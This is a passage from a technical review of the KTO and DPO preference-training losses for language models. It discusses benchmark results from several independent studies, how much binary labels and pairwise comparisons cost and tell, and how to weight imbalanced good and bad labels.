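The study also used extended versions of three of these benchmarks. Across the seven benchmarks and four models, KTO scored higher 12 times, DPO scored higher 8 times, and they tied 8 times. Most of the gaps are about as large as the variation between KTO runs that differ only in random seed. The clearest exception is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval, where KTO's average over three seeds is 1.8 points above DPO's single run. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap is about three problems. The researchers did not repeat the DPO runs, so the variation in DPO's scores is unknown.

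Pairing left many solutions unused. The researchers don't report the number of pairs, but their other counts limit it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they kept 6,422 generated solutions to 5,018 problems, with at most two per problem. So at least 1,404 problems contributed both a passing and a failing solution, and at most 3,614 solutions, or 56%, had no partner. These limits are the actual numbers if every problem contributed at least one solution, which is likely because each of the eight solutions generated per problem either passes or fails.

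In that case only 28% of problems produced a pair from eight samples. The formula gives 57% if every problem has a 10% pass rate and 99% if every problem has a 50% pass rate. A likely reason for the gap is that the model tended to solve a problem either every time or never. The researchers also sampled at a low temperature (a setting that controls randomness), which makes the eight attempts more alike.

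KTO could use the unpaired solutions, but it is hard to tell whether they helped. For the Qwen models, the KTO data also included 5,018 reference solutions as extra good examples, and it's unclear whether DPO had access to them. The DeepSeek runs used no reference solutions, so they give a cleaner comparison. In those runs, KTO scored higher on one benchmark, DPO scored higher on two, and they tied on four, although KTO may have had up to 3,463 additional solutions. The models were already well trained and neither method changed their scores much, so any benefit from more data would be hard to see.

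The experiment also limited KTO's advantage in data volume. Eight attempts per problem produced about 40,000 labelled solutions, all of which KTO could have trained on. The researchers kept only 16% of them, mainly because they allowed one passing and one failing solution per problem.

### What a judgement costs and how much it tells

Ethayarajh and colleagues don't measure how much cheaper binary labels are to collect. The closest measurements predate language models and compare numeric scores with pairwise comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. Each worker either gave numeric answers or said which of two items had the larger value. The researchers then converted the numeric answers into orderings and checked how often each method got the order wrong.

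| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
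| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate on all seven tasks. Two of the tasks, the taglines and the image results, had no correct answer, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are for whole tasks, and the workers who compared items saw them in pairs, so they may have given fewer answers. If so, comparing saved less time per judgement than the table suggests.

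These results show that scores can be less informative than comparisons, even though anyone can turn two scores into a comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, explains that expecting scores to be at least as informative assumes both kinds of judgement have the same kind of error. People don't compare items by scoring each one in their head and subtracting.

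Each comparison yields only one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can yield more. Shah and colleagues asked how accurately n judgements can estimate the quality of d items. In their model, the average squared error from scoring is d · σ_c² / n, where σ_c is the noise in one score. The error from comparing is proportional to d · σ_o² / n, where σ_o is the noise in one comparison. Both errors fall at the same rate as n grows, so comparing is more accurate when its noise is low enough. The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold, because its upper and lower bounds on the comparison error differ by a factor of at least 400,000. A practical way to choose is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

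A good-or-bad label carries at most one bit of information, like a comparison, and is less detailed than a 0-to-100 score. It carries less than one bit when one label dominates. If 90% of the labels are good, each carries about 0.47 bits on average. The advantage of single labels is that the judge reads one response instead of two.

Ranking many answers by comparing pairs takes many comparisons. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and 15 comparisons can distinguish only 32,768 of them, so a full ranking needs at least 16. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that, when pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons per problem grows at least as fast as K² log K for K candidates. Eight reliable scores would give the same order, but eight good-or-bad labels would only sort the answers into two groups.

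Choosing pairs well reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tested ways of ranking 100 items, which form 4,950 possible pairs. A tournament method that selects informative pairs did best at most comparison budgets, and the standard Bradley-Terry approach needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, found that 612 of the 1,225 possible comparisons among 50 images almost reproduced the full ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.986. A vision-language model judged those comparisons, so this result doesn't show how many people would need to make. DPO can learn from one pair per prompt, so a developer rarely needs a full ranking.

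Theoretical work on reinforcement learning doesn't show an inherent advantage for comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for many kinds of preference, learning from comparisons is little or no harder than learning from numeric rewards. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) finds no provable advantage for comparisons when human ratings are equally biased and uncertain. If comparisons work better in practice, it may be because people make them with less bias. Both papers compare preferences with numeric feedback, so their results apply to good-or-bad labels only by analogy.

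### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer can pay annotators to read 4,000 responses and takes at most one pair from each prompt. The middle rows use the formula above.

| How the developer spends the budget | Judgements | Pairs for DPO | Examples for KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 prompts, one response each, marked good or bad | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, four responses each, marked good or bad, 10% good | 4,000 | 344 | 4,000 |
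| 1,000 prompts, four responses each, marked good or bad, 50% good | 4,000 | 875 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 prompts, two responses each, compared | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 (split pairs) |

A developer who plans to use DPO should collect comparisons, since marking responses separately produces far fewer pairs. KTO gets 4,000 examples in every case, but when those examples come from split pairs, they contain only 2,000 judgements. Marking one response per prompt covers twice as many prompts as comparing does, but the labels then mix the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the question.

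The table assumes that reading is the only cost and that one judgement is enough. Wang and colleagues used three to five annotators per pair, then discarded tasks where the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall. This removed about three in ten tasks, so each usable pair took roughly four to seven judgements. Single labels need similar checking to be as reliable, and user feedback is rarely checked this way.

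Annotators can save some of this effort on easy pairs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared human ratings of text and spoken responses with ratings from an AI model. A single human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts where the AI's ratings of the paired responses were furthest apart, and on 49–52% where they were closest. The paper recommends two raters for prompts with a wide gap and three for the others, which cuts the cost of rating the wide-gap prompts by about a third.

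Mixing the two formats may be the best use of a labelling budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers how to divide a budget between true labels and cheaper judgements about which of two AI-generated guesses is closer to the truth. If a true label costs five times as much as a comparison, a budget of 1,000 buys 200 labels, 1,000 comparisons, or a mixture such as 100 labels and 500 comparisons. The paper proves that an estimate based on comparisons alone can stay wrong however many are bought, because the better of two guesses may still be far off. Some true labels are therefore always necessary, and comparisons are worth adding when they provide enough information for their price. The setting differs from training a language model on user feedback, because the paper estimates a statistic, such as how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, and its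 true labels are much more reliable than a user's thumbs-up.

Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing when they trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better answer, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7.

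## Independent comparisons of KTO and DPO

KTO's designers ran the tests that established its reputation. Four other groups have since trained KTO and DPO on the same data, mostly starting from models that had already gone through SFT or instruction tuning. Meng and colleagues used the two methods as baselines for SimPO, and Guo and colleagues did the same for PRO. Lahlou and colleagues wanted to know which loss worked best on their corrupted arithmetic data. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, KTO and two other losses without proposing a new method.

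KTO trained on split pairs in all four cases, so it saw the same responses as DPO and no extra unpaired labels.

| Study | Year | Model | Data | Separate tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | 2024 | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | None | KTO ahead on MT-Bench and on 8 of 12 academic tests |
| Saeidi and colleagues | 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | None | Tie on MT-Bench, KTO ahead on 9 of 12 academic tests |
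| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after SFT | UltraFeedback | Learning rate and beta | DPO ahead on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.0 and 4.0 points; on GSM8K, KTO ahead by 16.8 points with Mistral and a tie with Llama |
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The models' own answers, ranked by a reward model | Learning rate and beta | DPO ahead on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.3 and 7.2 points; on GSM8K, a near tie with Mistral and KTO ahead by 7.2 points with Llama |
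| Lahlou and colleagues | 2024 | Falcon2-11B after SFT | GSM8K steps with corrupted digits | Beta for KTO; beta, learning rate and epochs for DPO | DPO ahead on GSM8K, 58.9% to 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | Beta | DPO ahead on 4 of 7 measures, KTO on 3 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Pythia-6.9B | Anthropic-HH | Beta | KTO clearly ahead on win rate |

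### Chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two settings each. In the first, they fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations written by a language model, and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the second, they started from the released Instruct version, had it write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained it on pairs of the best and worst answers. Later they relabelled the Llama answers with a stronger reward model and trained again.

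Each cell below gives DPO's score, then KTO's. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 15.1, 13.1 | 10.4, 5.6 | 5.9, 5.4 | 7.3, 7.0 | 21.8, 38.5 |
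| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 18.2, 14.2 | 15.9, 12.5 | 6.5, 6.3 | 7.7, 7.8 | 38.7, 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8, 24.5 | 16.3, 17.9 | 6.3, 6.4 | 7.6, 7.7 | 40.3, 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3, 33.1 | 32.6, 26.4 | 7.0, 6.9 | 8.0, 8.2 | 49.8, 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relabelled | 48.2, 34.1 | 35.2, 27.3 | 7.0, 7.2 | 8.2, 8.2 | 54.5, 66.4 |

DPO beats KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in every row and on Arena-Hard in all but one. KTO still improved all four models on AlpacaEval 2, where their win rates before preference training were 8.4%, 6.2%, 17.1% and 26.0%. Its improvement was 70% of DPO's for Mistral after SFT, 67% for Llama after SFT, 76% for Mistral-Instruct and 50% for Llama-Instruct. On the relabelled data it was 36%.

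Some of these gaps are too small to reliably separate the two methods. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points for the raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. A test of 805 questions would produce roughly that much variation by chance, so the figures seem to cover the choice of questions and not the variation between training runs. If the errors of the two methods are independent, DPO's lead in raw win rate is about three standard errors for Llama-Instruct, between two and three for the models after SFT, and less than one for Mistral-Instruct. Similarly, the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard don't overlap for Llama-Instruct (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO, 24.3 to 28.7 for KTO), but they overlap heavily for Mistral-Instruct, the one setting where KTO scored higher.

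A judge's bias toward long answers doesn't explain DPO's lead in most of these runs. KTO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 1% to 5% longer than DPO's in three of the first four settings, and correcting for length widened DPO's lead in all three. KTO's answers were much shorter only for Mistral after SFT, where they were 23% shorter and the correction cut DPO's lead from 3.4 points to 2.0.

Response length mattered more in the 2025 runs. Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over the same range of beta values. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate was 19.80% for DPO and 14.60% for KTO. Correcting for length changed the scores to 18.36% and 17.39%, which narrowed the gap by about four fifths.

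MT-Bench results don't consistently favor either KTO or DPO. Guo and colleagues found KTO ahead, 5.98 to 5.52, while the most similar run by Meng and colleagues has DPO ahead by about the same margin, 5.9 to 5.4. In both of Meng's first two Llama settings, DPO scored higher when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and KTO scored higher when GPT-4 was. Meng and colleagues say that small differences on MT-Bench may be random, because it has only 80 questions and the judge grades each answer once. For the same reason, the MT-Bench result that Saeidi and colleagues obtained with Mistral-Instruct is weak evidence. They write that KTO surpasses the other methods, but they report 7.51 for both KTO and DPO, and 7.60 for IPO, another loss that trains on pairs. The model they had only fine-tuned on UltraChat scored 7.47.

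KTO beat DPO most clearly on open-ended answers in a test that used an older model and human labels. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 research model, on Anthropic-HH. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared its answers with the responses that crowdworkers had preferred. After the researchers tried several beta values for each method, KTO had a clearly higher win rate and a more reasonable answer length. The judge was told to consider conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, which would have counted against DPO, whose answers grew sharply longer in training. KTO's answers also grew longer when beta was 0.1. Their average length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and KTO's win rate fell by 6.6%. KTO did better with a beta of 0.03.

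### School arithmetic

When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, it scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO also led on AlpacaEval 2, by 12.5% to 7.8%, but its lead in arithmetic has held up better. KTO scores higher on GSM8K even in the runs by Meng and colleagues, which people usually cite as evidence against it. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between two equally accurate models has a standard error of about 1.9 points when both score near 40%. By that measure, KTO and DPO tie on the Llama model after SFT and on Mistral-Instruct. KTO is well ahead in the other three rows, by 16.8, 7.2 and 11.9 points. Saeidi and colleagues also found KTO ahead, 34.7% to 30.6% after SFT and 38.3% to 33.6% on Mistral-Instruct.

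In most of these runs, KTO lowered accuracy less than DPO did but did not improve the model's arithmetic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% of the problems before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 57.0% after KTO. With the relabelled data, it solved 66.4% after KTO. Only the Mistral models after SFT improved substantially with KTO, from 28.1% to 38.5% in Meng's run and from 26.8% to 34.7% in Saeidi's.

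None of this training data was chosen to teach mathematics, so a loss of mathematical skill is a side effect of the model moving towards better chat. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A higher rate improved chat but lost more of the model's arithmetic and general knowledge, and a lower rate did the reverse. KTO fits this pattern on the same model, falling between the starting model and DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. At the settings Meng and colleagues chose, KTO may have moved the model less far than DPO did. That would support the argument of Guo and colleagues that restraint matters more than label format, but it doesn't explain why KTO finished above both the starting model and DPO on arithmetic for Mistral after SFT.

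The result reverses when the pairs are about arithmetic. Lahlou and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on worked GSM8K solutions, after which it solved 55.43% of the test problems. DPO on pairs of correct and digit-corrupted steps raised this to 58.91%. KTO lowered it to 54.59%, 11 fewer problems than with SFT alone. IPO reached 56.40%.

DPO's lead of 4.3 points is a little more than two standard errors. Small choices in the set-up moved the score by as much or more. For example, adding three worked examples to each training prompt lowered DPO's score from 58.30% to 50.11% in another of their experiments. The 58.30% seems to come from the same DPO run that the main results give as 58.91%, or from a repeat of it, but a difference of about half a point isn't meaningful here.

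### One experiment, run three times

Three of the groups ran almost the same experiment, training a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback pairs after SFT, with DPO and with KTO. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Each cell again gives DPO's score and then KTO's.

| Test | Saeidi and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
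|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 61.6, 57.8 | 61.3, 62.4 | 61.8, 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.8, 45.9 | 53.1, 56.6 | 43.5, 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 30.6, 34.7 | 21.8, 38.5 | not reported |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | not reported | 15.1, 13.1 | 18.4, 17.4 |

The higher-scoring method changes from one column to the next on ARC and TruthfulQA. DPO's ARC score barely changes between groups, while KTO's ranges over seven points. On GSM8K, DPO's score varies more. The starting models were different, which may explain part of this variation. Before preference training, Guo and colleagues' model scored 51.5 on ARC, against 60.4 and 58.3 for the other two. A developer who read only one of these papers could reach a firm but wrong conclusion about which loss is better for question answering.

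Guo and colleagues also ran IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. KTO scored 25.69 and DPO 19.22, from a starting score of 2.40. This is the largest gap in KTO's favour in their Mistral results, and it seems useful because IFEval doesn't need a judge biased toward long answers. No other group in the table ran it.

Saeidi and colleagues make the strongest claim for KTO, that it consistently outperforms the other methods, but their data support a weaker one. For the models after SFT, they report averages on seven reasoning tests of 68.83 for KTO and 65.64 for DPO. But DPO's seven scores average 68.29. Its average on two question-answering tests in another table is 65.64, so they probably copied the wrong number.

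KTO's remaining 0.5-point lead depends on one test of cause-and-effect questions, where it scores 57.89 to DPO's 51.57. All the printed scores on that test are consistent with a set of 190 questions, which would make the lead 12 questions. On the other six tests, DPO is ahead by 0.4 points on average.

After SFT, KTO led DPO on eight of the twelve academic tests in this study, but on six of those eight the lead was about 1.2 points or less. It had larger leads on the cause-and-effect questions and GSM8K, and also on MT-Bench, where the result appears only in a plot. DPO's only lead of more than a point was on ARC. The two methods were even closer on Mistral-Instruct, where KTO averaged 70.62 on reasoning and DPO 70.34.

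Lahlou and colleagues incorrectly cite this study as finding that DPO outperforms its variants, when Saeidi and colleagues conclude the opposite.

### What each group tuned

Saeidi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a beta of 0.1, a batch size of 8 and one pass through the data for every method. Meng and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and tried four learning rates for each method and three values of beta for both DPO and KTO. They argue that earlier papers may have underrated tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. KTO did best in the study without tuning and worse where DPO was tuned more, so differences in tuning are an obvious explanation for at least part of the disagreement.

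Meng and colleagues' comparison is incomplete because DPO's settings are not neutral for KTO. KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, so if DPO does well at 5 × 10⁻⁷, KTO should be tried at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The highest rate Meng and colleagues tried was 1 × 10⁻⁶, the bottom of that range. They also used the Adam optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model) for all methods, while the original KTO runs used RMSProp. KTO may therefore have been undertrained, which would also fit its smaller chat gains and smaller arithmetic losses. However, Meng and colleagues did take care with the KTO baseline, and they thank Niklas Muennighoff, who co-wrote the KTO paper, for advice on training the KTO models.

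Lahlou and colleagues describe tuning each method extensively and separately, but for KTO they tuned only beta. They had chosen DPO's learning rate, number of epochs, warm-up schedule and optimizer through several rounds of search, and they reused those settings for KTO. The learning rate, 8 × 10⁻⁶, was much higher than in the other studies, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Lahlou and colleagues used a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. They also picked settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which they then used for the final scores. This inflates every method's score, and probably DPO's most, because DPO had the most settings to choose from.

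Guo and colleagues tested the same range of beta values for each method and kept its best results, which also favors methods whose scores vary more between settings. The best beta differed considerably between methods. On Anthropic-HH, it was 0.003 for the binary version of PRO and 0.03 for KTO, so comparing them at a single shared beta would have understated the best performance of at least one.

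KTO may depend less than DPO on careful tuning. Meng and colleagues and Saeidi and colleagues both trained the same release of Mistral-7B-Instruct, with different data and tuning. On GSM8K, KTO scored 38.8% in one study and 38.3% in the other, while DPO scored 40.3% and 33.6%. Two runs of each method are far too few to prove this, and the ARC scores in the last table show the reverse, with DPO stable and KTO not.

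The amount of training data may also matter. Saeidi and colleagues found that every method did best on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from a dataset of about 63,000 pairs. If this holds generally, training on the whole dataset, as is usual, compares methods past their peak and favors the one that degrades more slowly. But Saeidi and colleagues used batches a sixteenth the size of Meng and colleagues', so they made far more updates per pass through the data, and the result may not apply to other set-ups.

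### Better labels favoured DPO

The relabelling experiment is the most informative result here because the model, the prompts and the test stayed the same. When Meng and colleagues ranked the Llama answers with a better reward model, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, while KTO's rose from 33.1% to 34.1%. The gap between them nearly doubled, from 7.2 points to 14.1. Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between algorithms shrink as the data improve, but this holds only for DPO and some of its close relatives.

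This fits the prediction by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO does better than DPO on noisy labels and worse on clean ones. The other results roughly fit it too. KTO did best on Anthropic-HH, which crowdworkers labeled, and worst relative to DPO on pairs made by corrupting digits, where the labels are almost certainly right.

I would not put much weight on that ordering, since the datasets also differ in model, judge and subject.

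The relabelling result may have a cause other than noise. When all five candidate answers come from the same capable model, even the worst may be good, but splitting the pair still labels it bad. A more accurate reward model doesn't help, because it only picks out the worst answer more reliably. Meng and colleagues did not run the experiments that could distinguish the two explanations. Adding wrong labels to the relabelled data should let KTO catch up if noise is the cause, whereas labelling answers good or bad on an absolute scale should do so if splitting is the cause.

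### Online training and newer models

Liu and colleagues tested DPO and KTO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2025 to compare offline and online training. Two of the three authors also wrote the KTO paper, so the test is not independent. Models trained online with DPO, KTO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) had win rates against a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times those of models trained offline with the same objectives. In the runs by Meng and colleagues, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.1 to 1.3 times KTO's, and 1.4 times on the relabelled data. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but switching from fixed data to fresh samples seems to matter at least as much as switching between DPO and KTO.

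Liu and colleagues also found a way to close the gap with less compute. During training, they periodically replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model, and they limited how much any single token's probability ratio could affect the loss. With these changes, the offline versions matched the online ones, provided that the training responses were already fairly likely under the reference model. Developers can add both changes to DPO or KTO, so they don't favour either method.

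Online training also weakens the practical case for single labels. If a reward model scores new responses during training, creating a preference pair takes only one more response and one more score, and developers no longer have to choose a loss to suit whatever feedback users left.

Newer comparisons use models similar to those in earlier work. Guo and colleagues (2025) used Mistral-7B and Pythia, both from 2023. The August 2026 code study, which found KTO and DPO nearly level on most benchmarks, used Qwen and DeepSeek models of at most 7 billion parameters. These comparisons do not show how the two losses behave on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

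### Which of the original claims hold up

The comparisons support the claim that split pairs are enough to train a useful model. KTO improved on SFT in every AlpacaEval 2 comparison, and in the Mistral run by Guo and colleagues, its gain on the length-controlled score was 90% of DPO's. Someone with only single labels can expect KTO to improve their model.

KTO's advantage over DPO in arithmetic has shrunk and depends on the training data. After training on general chat data, models usually score higher on GSM8K with KTO than with DPO, by 4 to 17 points in the five runs with a clear difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods lowered the score, but KTO lowered it less. When the training pairs were built to teach arithmetic, DPO did better.

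DPO scored higher than KTO in all six length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, though two or three of the leads are within the noise. These results contradict the broader claim that KTO matches or beats DPO on the same data, at least for chat quality on this benchmark and at these model sizes. On academic question answering, neither method wins consistently.

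The independent comparisons cover models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, so they don't test the claim for the largest models that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, which had up to 30 billion.

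## When good or bad examples are scarce

Preference pairs split into single labels always supply good and bad examples in equal numbers. Labels that people give to one response at a time may not be balanced, and users' ratings of a product are usually lopsided. If 95% of the labels are good, a loss that weights every example equally puts 95% of its weight on making good responses more likely. KTO's class weights are meant to correct this, and Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's tolerance of extreme imbalance as one of its main advantages. Their experiment supports this claim at ten bad examples for every good one. In a later test at a hundred to one, KTO's output degenerated when good examples were rare, but not when bad examples were rare.

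### The weighting rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The fraction is the effective ratio of good to bad, meaning the total weight on good examples divided by the total weight on bad ones. For data with one good example to every ten bad ones, setting λ_U to 1 puts λ_D between 10 and 15.

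They found this interval by experiment rather than deriving it from the loss. On imbalanced samples of SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, an effective ratio of 4:3 worked best whether good or bad examples were scarce. On imbalanced samples of UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face recommends a narrower interval, from 1:1 to 4:3.

Both intervals lean towards good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is because producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they think an effective ratio below 1 may work better.

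Their runs on balanced data show roughly how much the choice matters. They trained a Mistral-7B model on split pairs from UltraFeedback after SFT and kept λ_U at 1, so the effective ratio equalled λ_D. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and HumanEval.

| Effective ratio | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
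|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

A ratio of 1 gave the best score on every test except HumanEval. On BIG-Bench Hard, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.33, which is inside the recommended interval, lowered the score by 7.2 points, while reducing it to 0.75, which is outside the interval, lowered the score by only 2.0. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points per score, so small differences there could be noise. Scores dropped most clearly at ratios of 0.5 and 2. A developer with data like UltraFeedback could reasonably start at 1:1 and treat 1.5 as an outer limit.

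### A worked case with 9,500 good labels and 500 bad ones

Suppose a product team has 9,500 good labels and 500 bad ones, and sets λ_D to 1. The rule requires 9,500 / (500 · λ_U) to be between 1 and 1.5, so λ_U must be between 12.7 and 19. Hugging Face's narrower interval gives a range of 14.25 to 19. Leaving both weights at their default of 1 would give an effective ratio of 19, far higher than any in the table above.

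The weights balance the two classes over the whole dataset, but the model updates on one small batch at a time. A random batch of 32 contains 1.6 bad examples on average, but the number varies a lot. The table is for λ_U = 19.

| Bad examples in the batch | Share of batches | Share of the batch's weight on bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 27% | 56% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
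| 4 or more | 7% | 73% or more |

About one update in five contains no bad responses, so the model learns nothing from it about what to avoid. In another third of the updates, a single bad response accounts for 38% of the weight. If that response is unusual or was marked bad by mistake, its effect is still multiplied by 19.

Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which for this dataset is 19,000² / 190,000, or 1,900. If good and bad examples vary about equally in the direction they push the model, the 10,000 weighted labels therefore give updates about as steady as 1,900 balanced ones would.

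When the effective ratio is 1:1, this number can never exceed four times the size of the scarce class. Another 9,500 good labels would raise it only from 1,900 to about 1,950, while 500 more bad labels would raise it to about 3,600. This qualifies the argument that single labels are valuable because they are abundant. A thumbs-up button may keep collecting good labels, but past a certain point only more labels from the scarce class make training steadier.

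Gradient clipping can also interfere with the weights on good and bad examples. Developers commonly shrink any gradient that exceeds a set size, and Ethayarajh and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 10 when they searched for their recommended settings. Batches with heavily weighted examples tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping can reduce the scarce class's influence and move the effective ratio away from the one the developer chose. Dividing both weights by 19 keeps the ratio and makes clipping less likely. It should change little else, because optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp already rescale each gradient by its recent size.

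### Reweighting, resampling and discarding

Resampling means drawing the scarce examples more often instead of giving them more weight. With 9,500 good and 500 bad examples, the team could fill each batch with 16 of each, so that every bad response appears 19 times for each pass through the good ones. Every batch then contains both classes, and no single example dominates an update. However, because the model trains on the same 500 bad responses repeatedly, it can learn to suppress those particular texts without learning what they have in common.

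KTO's loss limits this problem to some degree. With beta at 0.1 and the reference point at zero, a bad response whose implied reward has fallen to −30 receives 18% of the maximum gradient, so later repeats of a well-learned example have less effect. A single update with a weight of 19 isn't limited this way, because the whole weighted gradient is computed before the model changes.

Discarding the surplus is simple and needs no weights, but it would throw away 9,000 labels, leaving 500 good and 500 bad examples. By the measure above, those balanced examples are worth 1,000, compared with 1,900 for reweighting. On lopsided data, reweighting is therefore worth at most about twice as much as discarding.

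Some evidence suggests that KTO loses little performance when trained on less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with one randomly chosen response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The win rate fell from 65.2% to 63.1%, with a margin of 3.6 points on each figure. On UltraFeedback, the same restriction halved the data and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 50.0%. These runs removed both good and bad responses, so they show the effect of less data, not of imbalance. Together with the finding by Saeidi and colleagues that a few thousand examples can be enough, they suggest that discarding examples does little harm when the scarce class has several thousand and is riskier when it has 500.

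A compromise is to reweight mildly and keep the same ratio of good to bad examples in every batch, so that each update includes both. With 30 good and 2 bad examples per batch, λ_U needs to be between 10 and 15, and each bad response appears about 1.3 times per pass through the good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both describe using weights alone, so the case for this compromise comes from arithmetic rather than their experiments.

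Developers who use the Hugging Face trainer can arrange batches this way when they prepare the data file, because the trainer reads records in stored order. It does so because KTO's reference point depends on which responses share a batch. Developers should therefore not store all the bad examples at the end of the file, since that would create a long run of batches with no good examples.

### Dropping 90% of the good examples

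The main evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance comes from an experiment designed to test whether KTO benefits from training on split pairs, where every bad response has a good counterpart. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept all the bad examples and trained Llama-7B after randomly discarding larger and larger fractions of the good ones.

The most extreme KTO experiment discarded 90% of the good responses, leaving one for every ten bad ones. It weighted good responses by λ_D = 13.33 and bad ones by λ_U = 1, for an effective good-to-bad ratio of 4:3. At least nine in ten bad responses no longer had a preferred response to pair with. The KTO model still had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than a DPO model trained on all the pairs.

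The comparison puts KTO at a disadvantage in one respect, because DPO saw ten times as many good responses. By the effective-sample-size formula, the reduced and reweighted data carried about 15% as much information as the full data. KTO lost little performance despite this reduction, which is evidence against the idea that it depends on hidden pairs.

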